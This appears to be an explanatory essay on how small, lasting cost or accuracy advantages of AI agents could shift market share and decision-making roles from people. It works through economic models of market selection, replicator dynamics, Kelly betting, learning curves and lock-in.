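# How small, lasting productivity advantages of AI agents could turn into market share

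## What a small advantage is, and what it might displace

Market selection is the shift of sales, capital or employment from less productive firms to more productive ones. Economists have long used it to explain why some ways of doing business spread while others disappear. The idea can now also be applied to AI agents, which are software systems that pursue goals on someone's behalf with little supervision. If agents do a type of work slightly better, faster or more cheaply than people, and that advantage lasts, they might end up doing most of that work, including making the decisions it involves.

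Suppose two firms process insurance claims, and each has half of the market. People run one, and AI agents run the other at 5 per cent lower cost and the same quality. What will their market shares be in ten years?

Suppose that a people-run firm and an AI-run firm start with equal market shares and charge 100 to process a claim. Each claim costs the people-run firm 100 and the AI-run firm 95, and both owners put all their revenue back into the business. The people-run firm does not grow, while the AI-run firm grows by 5.3 per cent with each round of spending and selling. After ten years, the AI-run firm has 63 per cent of the market at one round a year, or 89 per cent at four. If the people-run firm learns to match its rival's costs after two years, the AI-run firm's share stops at 53 per cent in the one-round case. Customer behaviour could also change these results. If customers care only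 about price and can switch overnight, the AI-run firm can charge 99 and take nearly the whole market within weeks, but if they stay with their current firm out of habit, it may gain very little. The people-run firm could also dismiss its staff and rent the same agents, in which case the market stays evenly split but people no longer process claims at either firm.

### Measuring an edge

A productivity edge is a difference in cost, speed or quality per unit of output between two ways of doing the same work. Economists often state such differences in log points, which are hundredths of a natural-log unit. If one way costs 95 and the other costs 100, the cheaper one has an edge of 100 × ln(100/95), or 5.1 log points. For small differences, one log point is close to one per cent, and successive savings in log points can be added together.

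The usual measure of a whole firm's productivity is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour, capital and materials. Output per worker would be very misleading here. If a firm replaces nine in ten of its employees with rented computing and produces as much as before, its output per worker has risen tenfold, though its costs may have fallen by only 5 per cent.

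Five log points is small compared with the productivity gaps that already exist between plants. In American manufacturing industries as narrow as saw-blade making, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically gets almost twice as much output from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th, according to a 2012 research summary in the NBER Reporter, a periodical of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. A factor of two is 69 log points, and both plants are in business at the same time. Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues, economists at US statistical agencies and universities, found that the spread within manufacturing industries widened between 1997 and 2016. Some of the gap may come from inputs that the surveys miss, but these figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that the better producer soon takes the whole market.

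Persistence is how much of an advantage remains after a given time, and it depends on whether we compare agents with human workers or firms with each other. An agent's advantage over a human claims handler may last for decades and widen with each new model, but a firm that gets ahead of a rival by using the agent may lose its advantage as soon as the rival subscribes to the same one.

A productivity advantage affects market share, the fraction of a market's sales that goes to one seller, only if it is an advantage over other firms. The share also depends on whether sales are counted in claims processed or in revenue. If the AI-run firm charges 5 per cent less than its rival, it can process 51 per cent of the claims and still take in less than half of the revenue.

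### Firms, technologies and people

A firm is displaced when its customers or capital go to a competitor. A technology is displaced when producers stop using it, even if every firm survives. Workers or decision-makers are displaced when their work passes to someone or something else, even if no firm loses a customer. Economists call it adoption when existing firms take up a technology. In the claims market, adoption by the people-run firm removes the human staff faster than ten years of competition would, without changing market shares. The argument about gradual disempowerment, that people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over their functions, concerns the roles of workers and decision-makers more than the fate of particular firms.

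A decision-making role is a job or function whose holder chooses among options that commit money, people or other resources. A purchasing manager and a loan officer have such roles, but a clerk who types up the loan officer's letters does not. Most jobs mix decisions with other work, so agents could take over a great deal of labour while people go on making the decisions. Agents could also take over most of a firm's important decisions while replacing little labour, since a handful of people on a modest share of the payroll may make most of those decisions.

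The person who holds such a role on paper may not be the one who chooses. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a project. The superior finds out which project is best for her with probability *E*, and the subordinate finds out which is best for him with probability *e*. Finding out costs each of them effort. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, she approves what he proposes, because choosing blind could land her with something worse. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

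*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The second term covers cases where the subordinate has real authority. If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, he in effect chooses 81 per cent of the time, although his superior has the right to overrule him every time.

This can happen without the manager ever deciding to give up control. In the model, she gains (1 − *αe*)*B* from being informed. With a mediocre subordinate (*e* = 0.5, *α* = 0.8), that gain is 0.6*B*. With an excellent one (*e* = *α* = 0.95), it falls to about 0.1*B*, and because checking is as much work as before, she does less of it. An AI agent that gets a little better each year could likewise lead a manager to check less and less, with the organisation chart unchanged.

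Aghion and Tirole also found that overload and urgency shift real authority downwards, and a manager who faces thousands of agent-written proposals a day is both overloaded and pressed for time. In their model, some overload is useful to the firm because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him does not bother to look for good projects. This reasoning carries over poorly to AI agents, which don't need that encouragement, so only the burden of reading everything remains.

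They also considered a halfway arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop him afterwards at a cost. She then steps in only when the damage exceeds that cost. An AI agent works this way if it orders stock within a budget and its orders can be cancelled.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applied the distinction between formal and real authority to commercial AI systems. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Part of that authority may belong to the vendor. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, which fine-tunes a model toward values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances of a scenario called for it. The test used twenty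 scenarios with two options each, which is thin evidence about real management decisions, but a customer who cannot retrain the model does inherit its leanings.

### The argument from selection

An old argument in economics implies that a 5 per cent edge can matter even if nobody notices it or acts on it. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) starts from an extreme case in which everyone acts at random. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked blindly, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be later on, even though no traveller chose a road for its petrol. For firms, realised profit plays the role of petrol. A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible, and it gets that by doing better than its actual competitors.

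In one of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every businessman says he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital will still have lower costs and better odds of survival, so the industry comes to use less labour on average. By the same logic, an industry could come to consist mostly of AI-run firms without any manager replacing a person with an agent.

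Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in 1953. He argued that businesses whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising returns will prosper and expand while others lose resources, so economists can assume that firms maximise profit, whatever their managers are actually thinking. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes this passage and tests the argument.

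Alchian was more careful, partly because he considered luck. He borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping once the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, if very many AI-run firms started out, one staying ahead for a decade is weak evidence that it has an advantage. Alchian also emphasized imitation. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and copying spreads a method without changing any firm's market share.

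How strongly selection works depends on where firms get their money. Blume and Easley first modelled an economy in which firms can grow only out of retained earnings. The argument holds up there, except that selection favours the firm with the highest return multiplied by its owner's patience, which is the weight the owner gives to next year's income relative to this year's. Suppose the AI-run firm earns 1.053 times its rival's return, but its owner's weight is 0.90, against 0.96 for the owner of the people-run firm. Then 0.90 × 1.053 is about 0.95, which is less than 0.96. In the long run the people-run firm holds practically all the capital, because the owner of the more efficient AI-run firm takes too much money out of it.

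The argument weakened further when Blume and Easley added capital markets. They constructed examples in which investors with mistaken expectations grow richer over time and keep inefficient firms in business. An AI-run firm with no productivity advantage could similarly gain share because its backers are too optimistic.

Their theorem also describes the limit that the economy approaches as time goes to infinity. Neither the theorem nor Alchian gives a timescale. The process could take five years or eighty and still fit the theory, but these would affect people very differently.

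It is also unclear which traits win. Much of the older research measured productivity by revenue, but a plant can have high revenue because it is efficient or because its customers will pay more. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the two in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*. Plants with high physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, whereas plants with high revenue productivity charged higher ones, and efficiency and demand each separately affected survival. An agent that persuades customers to buy the expensive option could help its firm grow as much as one that cuts costs by 5 per cent. The ranking of traits can also change. Blume and Easley cite a warning by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter that the relative profitability of two ways of making decisions may vary with market conditions. If agents spread widely, wages might fall and computing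 might become more expensive, which could close a 5 per cent cost gap.

### What is different about AI agents

By late 2026, AI agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Consumer versions browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect. Their performance still varies by type of work.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give two reasons for handing a decision to an agent. It may choose better than its user would, or it may choose about as well, or even somewhat worse, for far less money and effort. An agent can also keep trying after repeated failures and watch a task for longer than anyone would pay a person to watch it. Part of its advantage therefore comes from doing work that people could do but mostly don't.

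Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents, while human know-how passes slowly from one person to the next. But rival firms can often buy the same agent, so the features that help it spread inside one firm also make it a poor source of lasting advantage over others. Identical agents in many firms will also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, a problem that a comparison of two firms would miss. Frequent upgrades make an advantage hard to measure, since an estimate made in January may describe a product that nobody uses by the summer.

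Decisions also differ from most other output because a small advantage can determine who has the final say. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which several reviewers consider a decision in turn, and each may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. Each reviewer's score is the probability of correcting an error divided by the probability of introducing one, and the reviewer with the highest score should go last. If a human reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and adds new ones in 4 per cent of cases, their score is 15. An agent that catches 55 per cent and adds new ones in 3 per cent of cases scores about 18, so it would have the final say in every case. The result applies to choices between two options with a known right answer, which excludes much of what managers do. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh expected that the last reviewer would usually be human for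 the time being, but they did not consider this inevitable.

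## Models in which the advantage stays constant

An AI-run firm that keeps a 5 per cent cost advantage for fifty years might gain market share only in the first year. It might instead grow slightly faster than its rivals every year and eventually have almost the whole market. Economic models differ on which happens, mainly because they make different assumptions about how lower costs turn into sales.

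### A gain that happens once

*The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity* (Melitz, 2003) describes an industry of many small firms, each selling its own version of a product to buyers who like variety. The elasticity of substitution (*σ*) measures how strongly buyers switch between suppliers when relative prices change. If *σ* is 5 and a firm cuts its price by 1 per cent relative to a rival's, the quantity it sells rises by about 5 per cent relative to the rival's.

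The most profitable price for each firm is its cost per unit multiplied by *σ*/(*σ* − 1). This puts every price 25 per cent above cost if *σ* is 5, and about 5 per cent above cost if *σ* is 20. Because all firms add the same percentage, a firm with 5 per cent lower costs also charges 5 per cent less. It sells more units but earns less on each, so its revenue rises by a slightly smaller power than its quantity does:

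*R*₁/*R*₂ = (*c*₂/*c*₁)^(*σ* − 1),

where *R* is a firm's revenue and *c* is its cost per unit.

Suppose that 100 people-run firms and 100 AI-run firms process insurance claims. When their costs are equal, each group has half of the revenue. Then the AI-run firms' cost per claim falls from 100 to 95. At an elasticity of 5, the revenue ratio becomes (100/95)⁴, or 1.23, which gives the AI-run firms 55 per cent of the market. At an elasticity of 20 the ratio is 2.65 and they have 73 per cent. (If the people-run firms instead cost 5 per cent more than the AI-run ones, 105 against 100, the figure is 72 per cent.)

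The shares then stay fixed, at 55 or 73 per cent for the AI-run firms, because time does not appear in the formula. With a 5 per cent cost advantage, these firms would reach 90 per cent only if the elasticity were about 44. With an elasticity of 5, their costs would have to be 42 per cent below those of the people-run firms. In Melitz's model, a better product at the same cost is mathematically equivalent to the same product at a lower cost, so a quality advantage has the same effect.

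These results depend on the two groups having equal numbers of firms and equal markups. With 300 AI-run firms and 100 people-run ones, the AI-run group would have 79 per cent of the revenue at an elasticity of 5, mostly because it would offer more of the varieties that buyers like. If the market had only two firms, the larger one would face less competition and could raise its markup, which would reduce its share.

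The edge can also change the number of firms, because firms have overheads. In Melitz's model, a firm's profit before overheads is 1/*σ* of its revenue. Suppose that each of the 200 claims processors took in $1 million a year when costs were equal, and that customers' total spending stays the same. At an elasticity of 5, a people-run firm's profit before overheads falls from $200,000 to $180,000. At an elasticity of 20, it falls from $50,000 to $27,000. If overheads are $30,000, the people-run firms lose money at the higher elasticity, and some of them will close. Their customers go to the remaining firms, and after about 32 closures the other 68 people-run firms can break even. The AI-run firms then have about 80 per cent of the market.

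Even this result assumes that nobody opens a new AI-run firm. The existing ones earn more than twice their overheads, so others have good reason to start one. If starting one is cheap, they will keep doing so until people-run firms can no longer cover their overheads. An advantage that moves only a limited share of customers between existing firms can therefore still eliminate one type of firm if customers switch easily and new firms can enter.

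The market for AI models shows that a large price advantage need not lead to a dominant market share. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies what software developers and firms paid to use language models, mostly through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to models from many suppliers. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with the same score on an index of benchmark results. Their share of tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge, rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent by August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December. If the two kinds were really equal in quality and the elasticity were 5, the tenfold price difference would have led buyers to use about 100,000 open-source tokens for every closed one.

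Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss important differences in the models' abilities. Buyers may also worry about privacy, customer support or an unfamiliar brand. But many buyers were slow to switch even when the product was identical. Several companies may run the same open-source model at different prices, and when Demirer and colleagues compared daily changes in those prices with usage, they estimated an elasticity only slightly above 1. They could not fully rule out that demand also affected prices, and customers might respond more over a longer period. If an elasticity of 1.1 persisted, a 5 per cent cost advantage would raise a company's share of revenue from 50 per cent to only 50.1 per cent.

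### A gap in growth rates

The outcome is very different if an advantage makes a firm's sales grow faster instead of just making them larger. This happened with the claims processors in the earlier example when their owners reinvested all their revenue. A firm can also grow faster if customers notice its lower prices only gradually and a few more switch each year.

Suppose that sales by AI-run firms grow at a rate *g* above the rate for people-run firms. The ratio of the two groups' sales then also grows at rate *g*. If *x* is the AI-run share, this ratio is *x*/(1 − *x*), which is the odds of share. Its natural logarithm, the log-odds, rises by *g* every year:

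ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)] at time *t* = ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)] at the start + *gt*.

The same relationship in terms of the share itself is the replicator equation,

d*x*/d*t* = *g* *x*(1 − *x*).

According to *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023), Taylor and Jonker first formalised this equation in 1978, in work on population biology. Economists used it to model competition between technologies and later between firms. If nothing else changes, the best type of firm ends up with the entire market.

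The time to go from one share to another is the difference in their log-odds divided by *g*. The log-odds of a 50 per cent share are zero, and those of a 1 per cent share are −ln 99, or about −4.6. Going from 1 to 50 per cent therefore takes 4.6/*g* years, which is 230 years for a growth gap of 2 per cent a year, 46 years for 10 per cent and 9 years for 50 per cent.

| Growth gap per year | 1 to 10% of the market | 10 to 50% | 50 to 90% | 90 to 99% |
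|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 years | 110 years | 110 years | 120 years |
| 10% | 24 years | 22 years | 22 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 4.8 years | 4.4 years | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |

These rates are in log points, as if growth compounded continuously. If AI-run firms' sales grow 50 per cent a year while their rivals' sales stay flat, the gap is 41 log points, and the AI-run firms need 11 years instead of 9.

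AI-run firms that grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market spend more than half of that time reaching 10 per cent, and for much of this early period their gains are barely noticeable. With a growth gap of 10 per cent, they gain only about a tenth of a percentage point in the first year, compared with 2.5 points a year when they have half of the market. Extending the first year's gain in a straight line would give an estimate of about 470 years to reach 50 per cent, ten times the correct figure.

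Average costs in the market would not change much either. As Fontanelli reports, the economist Stanley Metcalfe proved in 1994 that selection raises average productivity in proportion to the variance of productivity across firms, weighted by market share. That variance is very small when one type of firm makes 99 per cent of the sales. With two types and a constant productivity gap, it is 25 times as large when they split sales evenly as when one has 1 per cent.

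### From a cost edge to a growth gap

In the version of the replicator equation that Fontanelli describes, the growth gap between firms is roughly the productivity edge multiplied by responsiveness, which is how much faster a firm grows for each unit of extra productivity. An edge of 5 per cent gives a growth gap of 2 per cent a year if responsiveness is 0.4, 10 per cent if it is 2 and 50 per cent if it is 10. With that edge, AI-run firms could take 230 years to grow from 1 per cent of the market to half of it at the lowest of these values, and 9 years at the highest. Responsiveness is low where customers have trouble comparing or switching suppliers, and most of the studies that Fontanelli surveys found only a weak link between firms' productivity and their growth.

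For firms that reinvest everything, responsiveness is the number of times a year that they spend their money and earn it back. An AI-run claims processor with 5 per cent lower costs would need about 90 years to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market if it reinvested once a year, and 22 years if it reinvested four times a year. Faster work may therefore help an AI-run firm in two ways, by lowering the cost of each claim and by letting the firm reinvest its profits sooner.

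All these calculations assume that the gap persists, which is doubtful for any particular AI product. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been released by February of that year. AI agents as a group could still keep an advantage over people through many such changes, but that depends on future models as well as present ones.

Economists disagree about whether the replicator equation describes real markets. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, consider it a simple special case at best and suspect that researchers often choose it "simply because it is there". This is a fair criticism of papers that use the equation to explain why firms grow. Log-odds arithmetic is safer because it follows from the definitions of share and growth. At any moment, the log-odds change at a rate equal to the growth gap.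 Whether that gap stays constant as the market changes is an open question.

An advantage may shrink as those who have it gain market share, even if the technology stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, modelled disciplined traders competing with traders who rely on emotion and rules of thumb. Disciplined traders profit from other people's mistakes. As they take over more of the market, fewer mistakes are left to exploit, and the remaining traders benefit from more accurate prices. The gap between the two groups' growth rates is *θ* − *kx*, where *x* is the disciplined traders' share, *θ* is their advantage when they are very rare, and *k* measures how quickly that advantage declines as they spread. Their share stops changing when the gap reaches zero, at *x* = *θ*/*k*.

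In Zhang's numerical example, *θ* is 0.6 and *k* is 1.6, so disciplined traders end up with 37.5 per cent of the market. Their costs are 0.4 higher than those of the other traders. If AI removed that difference, *θ* would rise to 1 and their share to 62.5 per cent. They would take over the whole market only if their costs fell to 0.6 below those of the other traders. The numbers are illustrative and Zhang does not test the model on market data, but the mechanism seems plausible for any AI agent that makes money by exploiting human error. The mechanism would also be hard to detect early on, because when disciplined traders have 1 per cent of the market, the growth gap is 0.58, almost the same as a constant gap of 0.6 that would end in complete displacement.

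### Making many small bets

In betting and investing, we can calculate the growth gap from how accurate each side's beliefs are. Suppose two people bet repeatedly on events whose true probability is 0.55. One believes it is 0.55 and the other believes it is 0.50. Both have logarithmic utility, which means a given percentage change in wealth matters as much to them when they are rich as when they are poor. They therefore stake the fraction of their wealth that they expect to make it grow fastest in the long run, which is called Kelly betting.

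Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analysed a market of such people. The bettors trade a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Its price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the accurate bettor starts with 1 per cent of all the money, the price is 0.5005. The accurate bettor considers this cheap and puts 9.9 per cent of their wealth into tickets. Their wealth then grows by 9.9 per cent if the event happens and falls by 9.9 per cent if it does not.

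The other bettor takes the opposite side and gains or loses about a tenth of 1 per cent. Each time the event happens, the ratio of the accurate bettor's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. Each time it fails to happen, the ratio is multiplied by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The average change in its logarithm is

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005 per bet.

This is a growth gap of half a log point, so the accurate bettor needs about 920 bets to go from 1 to 50 per cent of the wealth. The gap stays constant throughout. As the accurate bettor gets richer, the price moves towards 0.55 and the tickets become less of a bargain, but the inaccurate bettor loses a larger fraction of their own wealth on each bet.

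Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that wealth in this market moves between bettors according to Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Suppose a statistician starts 1 per cent confident that 0.55 is the right probability and 99 per cent confident that it is 0.50. After every event, the statistician's confidence in 0.55 equals the accurate bettor's share of the wealth. In this model, then, a bettor with a small advantage takes as long to gain most of the wealth as a careful observer would need to become convinced that the advantage exists.

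Luck remains important for a long time. After 100 bets, there is about a 31 per cent chance that the accurate bettor has lost ground to the other. Even after 920 bets, the accurate bettor's share of the wealth has about a two-in-three chance of being between 5 and 95 per cent. A fund or firm that had made a few dozen large decisions could easily be behind a worse competitor.

If the two people make one bet a week, 920 bets take almost 18 years. At one bet every working day, they take less than four years, and at a hundred a day, about nine days. An AI agent that is only slightly better than a human trader could therefore gain a lot by finding more occasions to use its judgement. The number of decisions per year matters as much as the edge, but making up for a smaller edge takes a more than proportional increase in decisions. If the worse bettor believed 0.525 instead of 0.50, the difference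 in accuracy would be half as large, and the accurate bettor would need about 3,660 bets, four times as many.

The bets also have to be independent. An agent that approves 10,000 loans based on one forecast about house prices has in effect made one very large bet and many small ones. If the forecast is wrong, the losses will come at the same time, so counting the agent's decisions could greatly overstate how quickly its advantage adds up.

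How often people trade also affects whether they have time to copy the winner. Blume and Easley expect imitation to drive much of what happens in a small, slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, where people may learn from each other faster than they trade. In a well-developed financial market, trading may be much faster than learning, so money can move from worse traders to better ones before the worse traders change their methods.

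A less accurate bettor can survive much longer by deferring to the market. Many gamblers and investors stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that someone who stakes a fifth of the recommended amount bets just like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is one fifth their own opinion and four fifths the market price. If the inaccurate bettor does this when the accurate one already has nearly all the money, the price is close to 0.55, so the inaccurate bettor acts as if they believed the probability was 0.54. Their share of the money then shrinks about 25 times more slowly than if they staked the full amount.

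Bettors who stake less than the full Kelly amount have less influence on the price, because each bettor's weight in the price is their wealth multiplied by the fraction of the Kelly amount they stake. Someone who stakes a fifth has a fifth of the influence that their wealth would otherwise give them. Similarly, a human investor who mostly follows prices set by AI traders could keep their money for a long time but have little effect on where capital goes.

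### When accurate traders win

Blume and Easley coined the term "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that markets move resources towards people who make rational decisions. Economists had long used a version of it to argue that financial prices are accurate. Better forecasters would accumulate wealth and gain more influence over prices, which would then approach the true value of assets.

The first formal tests did not clearly support this. In 1991, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market, but their model took prices as given. Blume and Easley object that the traders in it are not really trading with each other. If the overconfident ones dominated the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and rational traders might be able to exploit those mistakes.

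Later models let prices respond to the traders. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if some traders have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only traders with correct beliefs survive in the long run. Blume and Easley extended this result in 2006 to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. They also assumed that the economy's total output stays within fixed limits. For the simple case in which events are independent and always have the same probabilities, their survey gives each trader a survival index,

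*s* = ln *β* − *I*,

where *β* is the trader's patience and *I* measures the distance between the trader's beliefs and the true probabilities. Traders whose index is below the highest one eventually have almost nothing. Their attitudes to risk make no difference.

For the bettor who believes 0.50 when the truth is 0.55, *I* is again 0.005. Even slight impatience can cancel out an advantage this small, as greater impatience did for the owner of the AI-run claims firm. A trader with logarithmic utility spends a fraction 1 − *β* of their wealth each period. If the accurate bettor spends 5 per cent between bets and the inaccurate one spends 4 per cent, the inaccurate bettor ends up with nearly all the wealth.

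Selection also depends only on how accurate traders are relative to each other. If nobody has correct beliefs, the money goes to whoever is least wrong, and prices stay wrong too. In the long run, AI traders could displace human ones without making prices accurate.

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) studies a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs eventually lose out, but with realistic parameter values this selection is "excessively slow". An investor's survival also depends on patience and risk aversion, so even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong to dominate the market.

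The slowness comes largely from how noisy investment returns are. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, analysed a market with one risky asset. With logarithmic utility, the gap in log wealth between an accurate investor and a mistaken one grows each year by an average of

½ × (error in expected growth / volatility)².

Suppose the mistaken investor is wrong by 2 percentage points a year about the expected return on an asset whose volatility is 18 per cent. The accurate investor's wealth then grows only 0.6 log points a year faster, and would take about 740 years to go from 1 to 50 per cent of the total. Two points a year is a serious forecasting error for a professional investor, but the asset's ordinary ups and downs almost completely hide it.

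More assets mean more bets each year. With 20 independent assets and an error of the same size on each, the 740 years would become 37. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found a similar effect in a calibrated model. An investor who misjudged expected returns by 20 per cent lost almost 95 per cent of their wealth in about 25 years, a growth gap of roughly 12 log points a year. They contrast this result with earlier studies of single-asset economies, where similar mistakes caused only modest losses. An AI trader that follows thousands of assets might thus displace people far sooner than an equally accurate one that trades only a stock index. In practice, many assets move together, so there are fewer independent bets than assets.

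The conditions under which accurate traders win are also narrower than they first appeared. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) considers traders who differ only in their beliefs. It finds that accurate traders win if either total output or relative risk aversion is bounded. Relative risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes risking a given percentage of their consumption. If it can rise without limit as people get richer, traders with worse forecasts may keep a substantial share of consumption forever. Even if two traders disagree more and more about what will happen, their disagreement leads to only small differences in their consumption when both dislike risk strongly enough.

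A firm's survival can depend even less on doing what economists consider optimal. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, in which firms that maximise the expected value of their future dividends almost certainly fail at some point, while firms following certain other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If new firms behave differently enough from one another, nearly all those still operating after a long time will be ones that did not maximise profits. So an AI agent does not necessarily help a firm last longer by pursuing the owner's financial interest more precisely than a human manager does.

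### Influence after the money is gone

A trader can lose nearly all of their wealth and still affect prices. Kogan and colleagues showed this in 2003 with an example that runs for 400 years. There are two traders with logarithmic utility, and both consume only at the end. Dividends grow by an average of 12 per cent a year, but one trader believes that they shrink by about 1 per cent a year. After 100 years this pessimist typically has less than a hundred-billionth of the wealth. Yet over a wide range of possible dividend histories, the stock's volatility is about 90 per cent a year, compared with 18 per cent if both traders were rational.

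The pessimist has this effect by betting on disasters. Claims that pay out in a disaster are valuable because that is when everyone most needs money, and the pessimist will pay a great deal for them. A trader with very little wealth can therefore have a large effect on the price of these claims, which in turn affects the stock price today, even though the disasters are extremely unlikely. In this example, the effect lasts for about a third of the 400 years.

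The belief in the example is extreme, and the result depends on when people consume. In 2009, Kogan and colleagues analysed markets in which people consume throughout their lives, using a stricter definition of influence. With constant relative risk aversion, which includes logarithmic utility, traders with worse forecasts had no lasting influence on the basic prices that determine all other asset prices. When risk aversion could rise without limit, some traders had lasting influence even though their share of consumption fell to zero. A trader's influence depended on how much that share fluctuated, and even a very small share can fluctuate a great deal relative to the economy's growth.

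## Models in which the advantage grows or is copied away

A firm's 5 per cent cost advantage is unlikely to stay constant. It may grow because the firm is winning business, or disappear because rivals copy whatever produced it. Economists use the term "increasing returns" for cases where a larger market share itself lowers costs or raises quality.

### Learning and reinvestment

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar learning curves in many industries. The usual formula is

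*c* = *c*₁*Q*^(−*b*),

where *c*₁ is the starting cost, *Q* is all output so far relative to the starting amount, and *b* sets how fast costs fall. If each doubling cuts costs by 10 per cent, *b* is 0.15.

Suppose AI-run firms have already processed claims for a year and have costs of 95 per claim, compared with 100 at people-run firms. Even if their sales never grow, their cumulative output doubles by the end of year one, again by year three and again by year seven. Their costs fall to 86, 77 and 69 at those points, and their cost advantage widens from 5 log points to 16, 26 and 37. People-run firms have handled claims for decades, so another year adds little to their experience and their costs hardly change.

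A wider edge also brings more sales, and more sales bring more experience. If responsiveness is 2 and the market's size is constant, the AI-run firms grow from 1 per cent of the market to half of it in about six and a half years, by which time their costs are about half those of the people-run firms. With a constant 5 per cent edge, the same growth would take 46 years. If each doubling of experience cuts costs by only 5 per cent, the AI-run firms still reach half the market in about ten years. Because experience widens the edge, the log-odds of their share would curve upwards instead of rising in a straight line.

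A firm's advantage grows only if its agents get better by doing the work and the firm keeps the improvement for itself. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents generate training data as they produce. They conjecture that agents will keep improving with more data after a person would have learned all they could. Whether the firm keeps that improvement for itself depends largely on who owns the data. If the agents' supplier trains its next model on every customer's work, the largest claims processor's experience lowers its competitors' costs as well. A firm's own experience is also worth less if each new general model outperforms the old one that the firm spent a year tuning.

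Profit can also widen a firm's advantage if the firm spends it on better agents. If $500,000 of testing and fine-tuning cuts the cost of each claim by 1 per cent, a firm with annual costs of $100 million saves $1 million a year and recovers its money in six months. A firm with annual costs of $5 million saves $50,000 a year and needs ten years, by which time the agent is obsolete. The larger firm recovers its money sooner because it can copy the improved agent at almost no cost. But if the supplier makes the improvement and charges by usage, both firms get it at the same price per claim. And if competition forces the larger firm to pass its savings on to customers, it has little profit to reinvest.

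### Lock-in

In a model the economist Brian Arthur published in 1989, customers choose one at a time between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half of the customers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, and they arrive in random order. If one technology gets far enough ahead by luck, every later customer chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer the other.

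For example, half of all customers might value an AI-run service 10 points more than a people-run one, while the other half have the opposite preference. If each service becomes one point more valuable with every customer it gains, a service that gets 11 customers ahead wins every later customer, and each service has an even chance of doing so. If the AI-run service is then made 2 points better for everybody, it needs a lead of only 9, while the people-run service needs 13. Since the lead moves up or down by one at random, the AI-run service wins with probability 13/(9 + 13), or 59 per cent. This falls to 23 per cent if the people-run service starts 8 customers ahead. If it starts 13 ahead, the AI-run service gets no customers, even though it is better.

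A small edge can matter much less than an early lead, and in most markets people have the early lead. Courts, regulators and customers are used to dealing with human staff. Lock-in would favour AI agents only if each agent became more useful as more customers adopted agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents of one type may work better with others of the same type, as with telephones on one network. An insurer's agent might also settle a claim with another agent in seconds but wait days for a person to reply. If agents from different suppliers can deal with each other, wider adoption helps agents as a group without locking customers in to one supplier. Arthur's result is weaker if the benefits of adoption level off, because both technologies may then survive.

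### Small differences in quality, large differences in revenue

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why some performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. One reason is that buyers cannot make up for lower quality with a larger quantity. For example, several mediocre surgeries do not add up to an excellent one. The other is that some performers can serve a huge audience at little extra cost, as a singer does by making a recording.

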